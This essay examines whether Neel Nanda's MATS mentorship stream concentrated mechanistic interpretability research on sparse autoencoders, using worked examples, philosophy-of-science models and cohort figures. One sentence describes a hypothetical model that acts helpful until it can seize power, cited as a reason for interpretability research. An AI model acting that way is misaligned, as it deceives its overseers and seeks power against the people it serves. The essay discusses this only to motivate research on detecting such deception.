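# Neel Nanda's mentorship stream and the concentration of mechanistic interpretability on one agenda

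## Who is Neel Nanda, and what field did his scholars enter?

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Researchers in this field try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Nanda is also one of the field's most active mentors, and about fifty people have worked under him as scholars of MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in AI safety research by pairing them with established mentors for a few months. Critics say his mentoring steered a young field towards his own priorities, above all sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Many projects in 2024 focused on these tools, and his team publicly lowered their priority in March 2025.

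Whether they are right depends partly on technical questions, such as what an SAE is for and what simpler tools exist, and partly on how MATS divides its mentors' time.

### What the research tries to do

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, plus some simple arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training makes small, repeated adjustments to the parameters to improve the network's performance on examples. Nobody chooses them one by one, so the network may work well without anyone knowing how. As Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in a July 2025 interview, researchers can see every parameter. They can also see every activation, an intermediate number the network computes on its way to an answer, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

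On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means recovering the source code from the machine code. By 2025 he was comparing it to biology. Evolution, like training, builds intricate things through many small changes, and biologists have learned a great deal about them without finding laws as tidy as those of physics. The second comparison is more modest, because a programmer can hope to recover all of the source code, while nobody expects a complete understanding of living things. Full understanding was the field's long-term ambition when most of Nanda's scholars arrived. It remained the main focus of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, until a shift within the past year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

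One of Nanda's own results shows what success in the field looks like. He studied the parameters of a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that the network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds numbers by combining rotations. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said this was the algorithm he was most confident was really there. However, the network was far smaller than a language model and performed only one task.

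Mechanistic interpretability matters to people worried about AI risk because a model's behaviour can mislead. Describing his stream for MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, Nanda contrasted a model that is helpful with one that acts helpful until it is in a position to take power. The two may behave the same way, but if their internal computations differ, someone who could read those computations could tell them apart.

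### Why a single neuron is hard to read

A natural place to start understanding a network is the neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number. Early work on image models found some neurons that each responded to a single kind of thing. If every neuron were like that, a researcher could understand most of the network by labeling them. But the same work also found a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

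The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons give only three pairs, but a thousand give 499,500. The drawback is that an observer can learn very little from neuron 1 alone.

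Two results from 2023 seemed to confirm that studying individual neurons was an unproductive way to understand language models. When Anthropic researchers scored how readable the neurons of a small one-layer model were, the median neuron got 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers generally accepted this view while SAEs were popular, and it was the main argument for building a tool that didn't rely on individual neurons.

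Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped find the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread that evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both images share. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately) have one main job.

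The blogger thezvi objected in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. On GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70% of a random sample of 500. That is still a large change, though better tools and a looser definition of "one meaning" could both have contributed to it. Nanda made the point about a looser definition himself. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

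Follow-up studies have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter on any one piece of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked the sparsity claim on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons at each step but a larger absolute number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

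None of this was known in 2023 or 2024, so it would be unfair to hold it against anyone who chose a project then. But it means the premise behind the wave of SAE work was less secure than it looked.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It represents each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single understandable concept.

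Suppose a researcher picks a point inside the model and records the activations there as a vector $x$. The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f$ with one number per latent:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how far $x$ points in some direction, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result up or down. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either zero (off) or positive (on). There are usually many more latents than neurons, and in a good SAE nearly all the latents are off at any moment.

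The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that are on. Training adjusts both matrices to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many examples:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

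The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total latent activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description. Researchers normally hold the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length 1, because otherwise training could push the penalty toward zero by scaling $f$ down and the columns up to match.

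A small example has two neurons and three concepts. Cat is the direction (0.6, 0.8), car is (0.6, −0.8) and bread is (−1, 0). The first neuron is positive for both cat and car, so it is polysemantic. A very cat-like input produces the activations $x$ = (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the cat direction.

In this example, an SAE has already found the three directions and uses them in both matrices. Each latent has an encoder bias of −0.05, there is no decoder bias, and $\lambda$ = 0.1. The cat latent is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.95. The car latent is 0.72 − 1.28 − 0.05 = −0.61 before ReLU, which turns it into zero, and the bread latent is also zero. The decoder outputs 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56). The reconstruction error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, so the loss is 0.1975.

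Compare a dictionary that simply copies the two neurons. It rebuilds $x$ perfectly with latents of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty is then 0.28, and tuning the biases only brings the loss down to 0.275. One cat latent is cheaper than two neuron latents, so training pushes the dictionary away from the neurons and towards the cat direction. That is the whole trick. (The cat latent reads 1.95 when the true amount is 2. The penalty always drags active latents down a little, and later designs changed it largely for that reason.)

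An SAE's latents come out of training without names, so a researcher has to collect the passages on which a latent is most active, read them, and guess what they have in common. The loss is low when the SAE's description is short and accurate, but that doesn't guarantee that the description will match human concepts or anything the model itself relies on. People in the field noticed this problem early. One of the project ideas that Lee Sharkey, another interpretability mentor, listed for MATS applicants was how to make sure that the network uses these latents, since training shows only that an SAE can recover them. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2024 and 2025 closer inspection had found that a latent labeled "God" responded to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

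### The linear probe, a much simpler tool

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect one labelled property. It computes a single score,

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and answers yes when $s$ is above zero. One easy way to get $w$ is to average the activations on examples that have the property, average them on examples that don't, and subtract.

Suppose the cat examples have activations (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8) on the same two neurons, with average (0.9, 1.2). The other examples are a car, (0.6, −0.8), and a loaf of bread, (−1, 0), with average (−0.2, −0.4). The difference between the averages is $w$ = (1.1, 1.6), and setting $b$ to −1.025 puts the dividing line halfway between them. A new input with activations (0.9, 1.0) scores 0.99 + 1.6 − 1.025 = 1.565, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as a cat. The car scores −1.645 and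 the bread −2.125, so the probe classifies both as not cats. It can't tell a car from bread because its examples were labeled only as cat or not cat.

A probe is supervised, meaning it is trained on labelled examples, and it covers one property at a time. An SAE needs no labels and is meant to list every property at once. If researchers already know what they are looking for, such as a request for help with cybercrime, a probe is the obvious choice, and it takes little enough compute to run every time someone uses the model. SAEs were supposed to also find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which probes can't do.

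Nanda's work on a network trained to predict Othello moves is a good example of why that promise mattered. Other researchers had trained the network and wanted to know whether it kept track of the board. Linear probes for "this square is black" and "this square is white" failed, so they used more complicated probes. Nanda followed up their work and told The Inside View that the network did represent the board in a simple linear way, but in terms of the current player's pieces and the opponent's, which is more convenient for predicting both sides' moves. A linear probe worked with these labels, so the earlier failures had wrongly suggested that the information wasn't there in any simple form.

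Probes also significantly predate mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda pointed out to 80,000 Hours, where he called himself "a big convert" to them. A newcomer hoping to make a mark in 2024 might reasonably have found them dull.

### From Anthropic to Google DeepMind

Nanda came to the field quickly and without a doctorate. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, after internships at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading. Nanda writes in *About Me* that he then spent a year finding out what AI safety research involved, with internships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at DeepMind and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He told The Inside View that nothing he did that year really clicked.

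Then Anthropic hired him to work under Chris Olah, who had led most of the early work on how image models work internally. There Nanda co-wrote two papers that became standard reading, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The second describes a mechanism that lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "Neel Nanda" has appeared several times in a text, then at the next "Neel" the mechanism finds what followed that word before and predicts "Nanda". The researchers first found it in models with only two layers and then in every larger one they checked. This was a strong argument that researchers could learn about larger models by studying toy ones, which a newcomer can do with little computing power.

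After leaving Anthropic, he worked independently. During this time he worked on the modular addition result, which he has said convinced him to stay in the field. He also began to teach. He built TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models, and wrote a long glossary of the field's jargon. His YouTube channel began with a three-hour commentary on the *Mathematical Framework* paper, and viewers told him they had understood the paper only after watching it. He later posted hours of himself doing research live. Someone learning mechanistic interpretability in 2023 could easily have used his library, glossary and videos before applying to work with him.

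He joined DeepMind in early 2023 as an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda took over. In a second interview with 80,000 Hours, at age 26, he said this happened by accident. He credited his rise mostly to luck and timing, because a person in a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced members for reasons only loosely related to how good they are.

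He still holds the post. IBTimes UK wrote in October 2026 that he "leads interpretability at Google DeepMind", which is slightly too broad because Been Kim runs another interpretability team there. *Neel Nanda*, his profile for the training programme MATS, describes him more accurately as a senior research scientist and leader of the mechanistic interpretability team. According to the profile, he has been more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network completely or almost completely.

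### How MATS works

MATS is independent of any university or AI company, though many of its mentors work at the big laboratories. A stream is the group of scholars (MATS now calls them "fellows") that a mentor or small group of mentors selects and supervises. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each stream is organised around a research agenda. Applicants first choose a broad track, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to as many streams within it as they like. After mentors rank applicants and applicants rank streams, a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors.

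Streams differ a lot in how much say scholars have over their topic. In the MATS listing for autumn 2026, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream say they will assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholar, while a biosecurity mentor offers wide latitude and invites ideas he hasn't thought of. Sharkey asked his applicants to write their own project proposals.

In summer 2023, MATS had three phases: remote training through reading and discussion, research in Berkeley, and an extension that scholars could apply for. By the following winter, MATS had dropped the training phase for everyone except Nanda's scholars, who took a month-long remote curriculum. They spent two weeks learning the subject and two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, which helped determine who continued. According to MATS, nineteen people had finished his training phase in the previous round, and nine had continued.

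The research phase is the core of the programme. It now lasts ten to twelve weeks, full time, in Berkeley or London, with a stipend, housing and office space. Mentors have a say throughout the programme, including in who stays on. Scholars can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. In recent cohorts about 80% of applicants got one.

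MATS can't supply mentors in bulk. It pays for nearly everything else, and it describes its role as lowering the barriers that keep senior researchers from taking people on. Scholars can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor, or 12 of the 480 hours in a twelve-week programme of forty-hour weeks. Many mentors give more, and research managers on the MATS staff also meet most scholars weekly. MATS does not explicitly call mentor time its bottleneck, but the arrangement makes little sense otherwise. Nanda's response to requests for mentorship also suggests that mentor time is scarce. He told 80,000 Hours that he refers everyone who writes to him for mentorship to MATS, and he advised listeners to try someone more junior instead.

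Nanda's stream was never the only one on interpretability. Other mentors included Sharkey, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research group FAR AI, and Arthur Conmy, a colleague on Nanda's team who had been through MATS.

### How small the field was

Nobody seems to have properly counted the researchers in mechanistic interpretability, and the available figures are remarks from interviews. In 2023, the host of The Inside View described the field Nanda had entered as five people working on a beautiful problem. Nanda agreed, and said that it had since grown to "30 to 50". In July 2025, Wiblin said there had been "probably a handful" of people five years earlier and that there were now "potentially hundreds".

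These figures are guesses, and they may not measure the same thing, since someone who writes one paper during a three-month programme is less involved than a full-time laboratory employee. The rough growth is still believable, from about five people around 2021 to a few dozen in 2023 and hundreds by 2025. Around 2023, a mentor who took nine people at a time was supervising a noticeable part of the field.

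## What is the criticism, and when would concentration on one agenda do harm?

Very few people have argued in print that Nanda's mentoring shifted what the whole field worked on, and nobody seems to have published the full case against him. One essay makes the criticism in a single sentence. Several other complaints concern related matters, but a reader could easily mistake them for complaints about his mentoring.

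### What critics have written

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a FAR AI researcher who also mentored interpretability scholars at MATS, wrote a Substack essay called *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He wrote that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) quickly became very popular, and he gave much of the credit to Nanda's charisma and the number of "excitable young people" working under him. He discusses Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs, so he wrote the essay after March 2025. He probably wrote it in October 2025 or later, because he also mentions the Minkowski representation hypothesis, an account of how models store concepts that researchers proposed that month.

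This is weak evidence, although Garriga-Alonso was well placed to know the people involved. He gives no figures, and he says he didn't follow the excitement at its height in 2024. He was working on small recurrent networks that he could analyse by hand. Right after the remark about Nanda, he mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that talked constantly about the bridge because researchers had amplified the matching concept in an SAE. That demonstration must have drawn some people to SAEs too.

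He also isn't sorry that SAEs became popular. He thinks they are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and that the people who now tell him SAEs don't work are overcorrecting.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind post from December 2025, drew a harsher comment. The post explained that Nanda's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would judge its methods by measurable progress on safety-relevant tasks, an approach the team calls pragmatic interpretability. The commenter thanked Nanda for writing the post, since most people change direction quietly, but said the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture". The genius he named was Chris Olah, Nanda's former boss at Anthropic, rather than Nanda. He wrote that complete reverse-engineering had been the dominant approach for years and that the outcome was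 entirely foreseeable.

The commenter is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He says he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper whose lead author was Hendrycks. He links to an older post on open problems that the LessWrong user Dan H has claimed as joint work. He also links to an article by Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which blames the field's lack of results on a flawed founding assumption. (The article says that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025. What the team deprioritised was SAEs.)

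After readers disagreed with the comment, Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised and asking them to mark what they objected to. One commenter accepted the point about hero worship but thought it applied to society in general. Another answered that in many areas a few people matter far more than the rest, and that the community was right to appreciate this. Neither commenter applied the criticism to Nanda.

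Another long comment under the same post reads at first like an attack on him. Its author is evidently Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, since other commenters call him Richard and he refers to his own theory of "coalitional agency". Ngo objected to asking in advance how research will have an impact, because Newton and Darwin could never have answered that question. He also complained that most of AI safety had stopped even trying to solve the central problem, and his examples included model evaluations, forecasting and safety cases.

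After pushback from a commenter called Rohin, presumably Nanda's colleague Rohin Shah, Ngo edited his comment to say that this larger complaint was "not primarily about Neel" or pragmatic interpretability. He also said that mechanistic interpretability is one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. He suggested that effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, might have steered his generation away from fundamental science. If so, a shared culture can narrow a field without any one mentor causing it.

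David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered the post in a workshop talk. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that Venetian glassmakers were selling in 1600. Spectacles were very useful, but Galileo pointed his lenses at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. Bau thinks the most important use of interpretability is to help people learn from AI systems, and that the field does too little of it. He doesn't blame anyone for this neglect or discuss mentoring.

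Critics of the hype around SAEs also targeted Anthropic. *EIS XIII* (2024), a blog post from the middle of the boom, accuses the company of overselling its results and complains about the "laundry list" of posts from Anthropic and its employees whenever new interpretability research comes out. The post adds that peer review normally restrains such claims and that Anthropic doesn't take part in it. So a newcomer choosing a project in 2024 could have become enthusiastic about SAEs through Anthropic without ever meeting Nanda.

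### The claims inside the criticism

An agenda is a line of research with its own goal, methods and idea of what counts as progress. Agenda concentration means that a large share of a field's people work on one agenda, whatever the cause. Turning that into a criticism of Nanda's stream takes four claims:

1. Many newcomers to the field passed through his stream.
2. The stream steered them to SAEs, which they would otherwise have been less likely to choose.
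3. Other agendas lost people as a result.
4. The field was worse off than it would have been with a more even spread.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A mentor might train a third of a field but let everyone choose their own topic. He might steer them all to SAEs without taking anyone from other agendas, if they would otherwise have taken jobs in software. And other agendas might lose people who would have found nothing by working on them.

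None of the critics above asserts all four. Garriga-Alonso comes close to the first two, but he would probably dispute that the field was worse off, since he wants more work on SAEs. Hendrycks thinks it was worse off, but his complaint covers mechanistic interpretability as a whole and the admiration for Olah. Nanda's own team gave the critics some support on SAEs specifically, writing that the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

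We can largely settle the first three claims by counting people and listing projects. The last is harder because it depends on what people would have found if they had worked on something else. Philosophers and economists have studied that question in general terms, but none of them modelled a case like this one, in which a training programme places newcomers with a mentor. Their results therefore need some adjusting before we can apply them to Nanda's stream.

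### Why a field should hedge

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a classic argument for spreading researchers across methods in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose a community has two methods for solving a problem, and each method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it. If the community only needs someone to succeed, it may do best by putting some people on the method that everyone agrees is less promising.

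Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty researchers can work on method A or method B. There is a 60% chance that A can work at all, and if it can, each person on it has a 20% chance of getting it to work. B is the same, except that the chance that it can work at all is only 30%. With $n$ people on a method, its chance of success is

$$p_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.8^{n}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_B(n) = 0.3\,(1 - 0.8^{n})$$

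If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$. Different splits give these results:

| On A | On B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.593 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.616 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.664 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.660 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.297 |

The best split is 13 people on A and 7 on B, even though A is twice as promising. The twentieth person on A adds less than 0.002 to its chance of success, because the other nineteen have already tried nearly everything. The first person on B raises its chance from 0 to 0.06. Even an equal split does clearly better than putting everyone on A.

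Kitcher also asked how a community could reach a good split with nobody in charge. If every researcher simply joins the more promising method, all twenty end up on A. But suppose they want credit, and the people on a successful method share it equally. Someone on A with nineteen others can then expect about 0.03 of a success, and could expect 0.06 by working on B alone. People keep moving until the split is 15 to 5, when nobody gains by switching. The desire for credit thus gives the community a 0.664 chance of success, almost as high as a planner could achieve.

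A training programme might weaken this effect. A MATS scholar needs a mentor to get in and that mentor's endorsement to get an extension, so they could lose more by switching to method B than the formula allows for. This is an inference from how the programme works, and confirming it would require evidence from scholars who wanted to do something else but felt they couldn't.

The best split also depends on the size of the field. With the same numbers but only five researchers, all five should work on A, which gives 0.40 against 0.39 for a 4–1 split. Putting someone on B only becomes worthwhile with seven researchers. These thresholds are specific to the example, but in general concentration does little harm while the leading method still has plenty of useful work for the next person. It was easier to justify when mechanistic interpretability had five people than when it had several dozen.

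The calculations so far assume that everyone knows the odds. Suppose instead that the community is wrong about A, and the chance that it can work at all is really 20%. If all twenty people work on A, they succeed with probability 0.20, while the 13–7 split succeeds with probability 0.38. Ngo's and Bau's arguments about curiosity matter for concentration in this case. If nobody can tell in advance which research will succeed, researchers who all follow one person's forecast are taking a bigger risk than they realise, even if the forecaster is very good.

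Nanda's team would agree with only part of this. The Google DeepMind post compares basic science without clear milestones to fumbling in the dark, and recommends tasks with quick feedback because they correct bad forecasts sooner. But it also describes complete reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and says the work needn't stop. Its advice to take up pragmatic interpretability is for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. Kitcher's model is about the same person, but in it the right choice depends on how many people are already on each side.

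The example also assumes that the two methods are independent, but real methods often aren't. SAEs and linear probes both look for directions in a model's activations. If models store their important concepts in some other form, both methods will work less well, so moving seven people from SAEs to probes would be a poor hedge. Studying a model's weights directly might be a better one. Garriga-Alonso reports that Lee Sharkey's group turned to this approach after giving up on SAEs for theoretical reasons.

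### How a field can drop a good idea too early

Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, studied researchers who have to find out how good methods are by using them. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) opens with the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected early on that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea for about thirty years, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that it was right.

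In Zollman's model, each researcher starts with a guess about how well each of two methods works. They use the one they think is better, get a noisy result, share it with the researchers they are connected to, and update their guesses. If everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky run with the better method can lead the whole community to abandon it. The mistake is then permanent, because nobody is using that method and no new evidence about it comes in. If the researchers are arranged in a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly, and somebody usually keeps using the better method long enough to correct the mistake. However, the community takes longer to agree. Zollman got a similar benefit by giving researchers stubborn initial beliefs, but when he combined stubbornness with poor communication, they took too long to agree. He calls the diversity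 transient because it has to last for a while and then end.

In Zollman's model, the lasting danger is that researchers wrongly believe an unused method doesn't work and never collect the evidence that would correct them. When they crowd onto an overrated method, they keep collecting evidence about it and will eventually find out that it is overrated, which is roughly what happened with SAEs. On this view, a critic of Nanda's stream should worry less about how many people tried SAEs than about whether anyone was still testing the alternatives.

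Zollman's result also holds in fewer cases than it first seemed to. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor re-ran the model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two methods are nearly equally good. In easier conditions, a fully connected community is just as reliable and reaches an answer faster.

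Interpretability in 2024 fits some of that description. The field was small, and its results were hard to interpret. Nanda's team says that in the six months after Anthropic's first major SAE paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped. Nobody knows how close the rival methods were. The hard case is therefore plausible, but it would be a stretch to treat Zollman's result as a finding about this field.

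### What happened when star scientists died

A model can show only that harm is possible. The best evidence on whether prominent researchers actually hold fields back comes from the life sciences. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 scientists who had died while still active, from a list of nearly 13,000 elite American life scientists. Such deaths usually have nothing to do with the state of the field, so they help isolate the effect of losing a leader.

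They defined each star's subfields as the papers closely related to something the star had published, using the medical database PubMed's algorithm for suggesting similar articles. They compared these subfields with those of similar stars who had not died. After a star died, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and other researchers published about 8% more. The papers by these other researchers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and drew on a different body of earlier work. Many of these researchers had not been active in the subfield before.

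The economists found little sign that the stars had used control over grants or journals to exclude outsiders. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice while the star was alive. After the star died, though, they were slower to enter fields where the star's surviving collaborators controlled grants or journals.

This is the strongest general reason to take the criticism seriously, because it shows that a respected person can put others off without doing anything wrong. But it doesn't fit Nanda's case well. The study is about people who stayed out of a star's area, while the complaint about his stream is that it drew too many people in. The study also measured papers and citations, and a field can produce more of both without getting closer to the truth. Nanda is also still alive, and he has publicly turned away from SAEs and explained why, so anyone waiting for him to lose interest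 didn't have to wait long.

The drop among collaborators also suggests that the stars had been making the people around them more productive, which is one argument for having a star.

### What a field gains from crowding together

Researchers who work on the same thing can share tools. When SAEs first appeared, they were difficult to train, and a common fault was dead latents, which never switched on. Garriga-Alonso lists some of the fixes that followed. "Ghost grads" kept latents alive. Top-K SAEs allow only a fixed number of latents to be on, and a later version, Batch Top-K, is now standard in open-source SAEs. Others built SAEBench, a shared set of tests. Twenty people working on twenty different methods would have had to solve such problems separately, and most would have run out of time.

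Kitcher's formula can allow for this, but my invented numbers did not, because they assumed that each person who joined a method added less than the one before. If a method needs shared software and a few experienced users before anyone gets far with it, the fifth person may add more than the first. In an extreme case, where each method needs fifteen people to work at all, neither method would work under the 13–7 split that looked best.

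But good tools also keep researchers on the same method. Once the software exists, the next SAE project takes much less work than the first project on anything else, so an early lead can grow even if the method is no better than the alternatives.

The other big advantage is supervision. The twenty researchers in the example are interchangeable, but newcomers with and without a good mentor are not. Suppose thirteen people work on A with good supervision and seven on B with none. The split still beats putting all twenty on A with good supervision, as long as the seven together achieve more than one well-supervised researcher would. They might not manage even that, because beginners can easily spend three months on a question that an experienced person would have told them to drop in the first week.

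The commenter's general point that a few people matter far more than the rest also applies to mentors. If Nanda was much better than most at choosing problems and training people, it made sense to send him many of the newcomers and accept some concentration on his interests as a result. That is a reason for him to teach many people, but not for all of them to work on the same thing, since a good supervisor can supervise several agendas at once, up to a point.

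The harm also depends on where his scholars would have gone without him. If a newcomer would have joined another mentor on a different agenda, that agenda loses a researcher. But the field probably gains from a newcomer who would otherwise have had no mentor, even if they spend the whole programme on SAEs.

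## How large was Nanda's stream, and how did his priorities reach newcomers?

In the winter of 2023–24, ten of the 63 scholars at MATS worked under Nanda, while the average mentor had about three. This round is the most useful for judging the criticism because its research began in January 2024, at the start of the year in which so many projects turned to SAEs.

### Three cohorts in numbers

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Share of work on interpretability | Scholars under Nanda |
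|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | about 20% of final projects (mechanistic only) | 9 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 44% of research | 10 |
| Summer 2024 | – | 39 | 35% of research (planned) | – |

Some of these figures are rough. MATS says it had 20 winter mentors but lists 23 by name, and the figure of 39 for summer 2024 is one mentor's count. The winter round was MATS's fifth, and in December 2025 Nanda was taking applications for the tenth.

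The first round's percentage covers mechanistic interpretability, while the second's, which is more than twice as large, covers the wider category of interpretability. One mentor whom MATS listed under the wider heading said that neither they nor their fellow mentor Stephen Casper worked on interpretability in any narrow sense. At the symposium that closed the winter round, 52% of talks featured interpretability of some kind and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, so the fairer comparison is between about 20% and 37%.

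That is still a large increase for half a year, but Nanda's stream grew by only one person in that time, so most of the growth probably came from other mentors. Garriga-Alonso, one of the mentors who joined that winter, later linked the popularity of SAEs to Nanda.

Nanda's ten scholars were about 16% of the cohort of 63. His share of the interpretability scholars depends on whether MATS's 44% figure counts people or projects, which MATS didn't say. If it counts people, there were about 28 interpretability scholars, and he had 36% of them. If it counts projects, his share was a little lower, because his scholars worked in pairs. Assuming they had five projects between them and everyone else worked alone, there were 58 projects. About 25 of those were on interpretability and involved about 30 people, which would make his share 33%. The same calculations with the 37% figure give him between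 38% and 43% of the scholars in mechanistic interpretability.

So he supervised about a third of one round's interpretability scholars. People also entered the field outside MATS, through university laboratories, companies and independent work. MATS estimated at the time that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, and ten people are 2% of that. But Nanda thought 30 to 50 people were working on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and ten newcomers a round is between a fifth and a third of that number. Even if the true number was twice as high, few other people can have been training so many.

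The best available figure for everyone Nanda has supervised comes from Wiblin, who introduced him on 80,000 Hours in 2025. Wiblin said Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years and that seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. He didn't limit the figure to MATS, but most of the 50 could easily have been MATS scholars, because Nanda would reach that total in five or six rounds of nine or ten scholars each.

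### Why one mentor had ten scholars

When MATS surveyed mentors about the winter round, 95% said that taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects, which gave them a reason to keep their streams small. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that lots of researchers supervise people grudgingly but he finds it "really fun", and that he can have far more impact by making ten or twenty other researchers better.

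MATS also had a say in the decision. It was short of money that winter and couldn't give its mentors all the scholars they wanted, so its executive team gave out places where it thought one more scholar would be worth most, up to a maximum that each mentor set. MATS explained that a first scholar for a new mentor might be worth more than an eighth for an experienced one. Nanda got ten scholars, so MATS must have thought his stream was an especially good use of places.

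When money limits the number of places, each place in one stream leaves one fewer for the others, which matters for the claim that other agendas lost people. Some of Nanda's ten places could presumably have gone to mentors with different agendas. But MATS didn't say which mentors had wanted more scholars, and some of those mentors may have worked on interpretability too.

When MATS chose mentors, it considered how each one would affect the ideas and talent in AI safety as a whole. It warned that backing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field, because a cohort of about sixty was large compared with its 500 researchers. It aimed for what it called a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

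### How his preferences reached newcomers

Applicants to the winter round had to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, working on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and then show Nanda what they had found. They could choose the problem, but it had to be one that would impress him.

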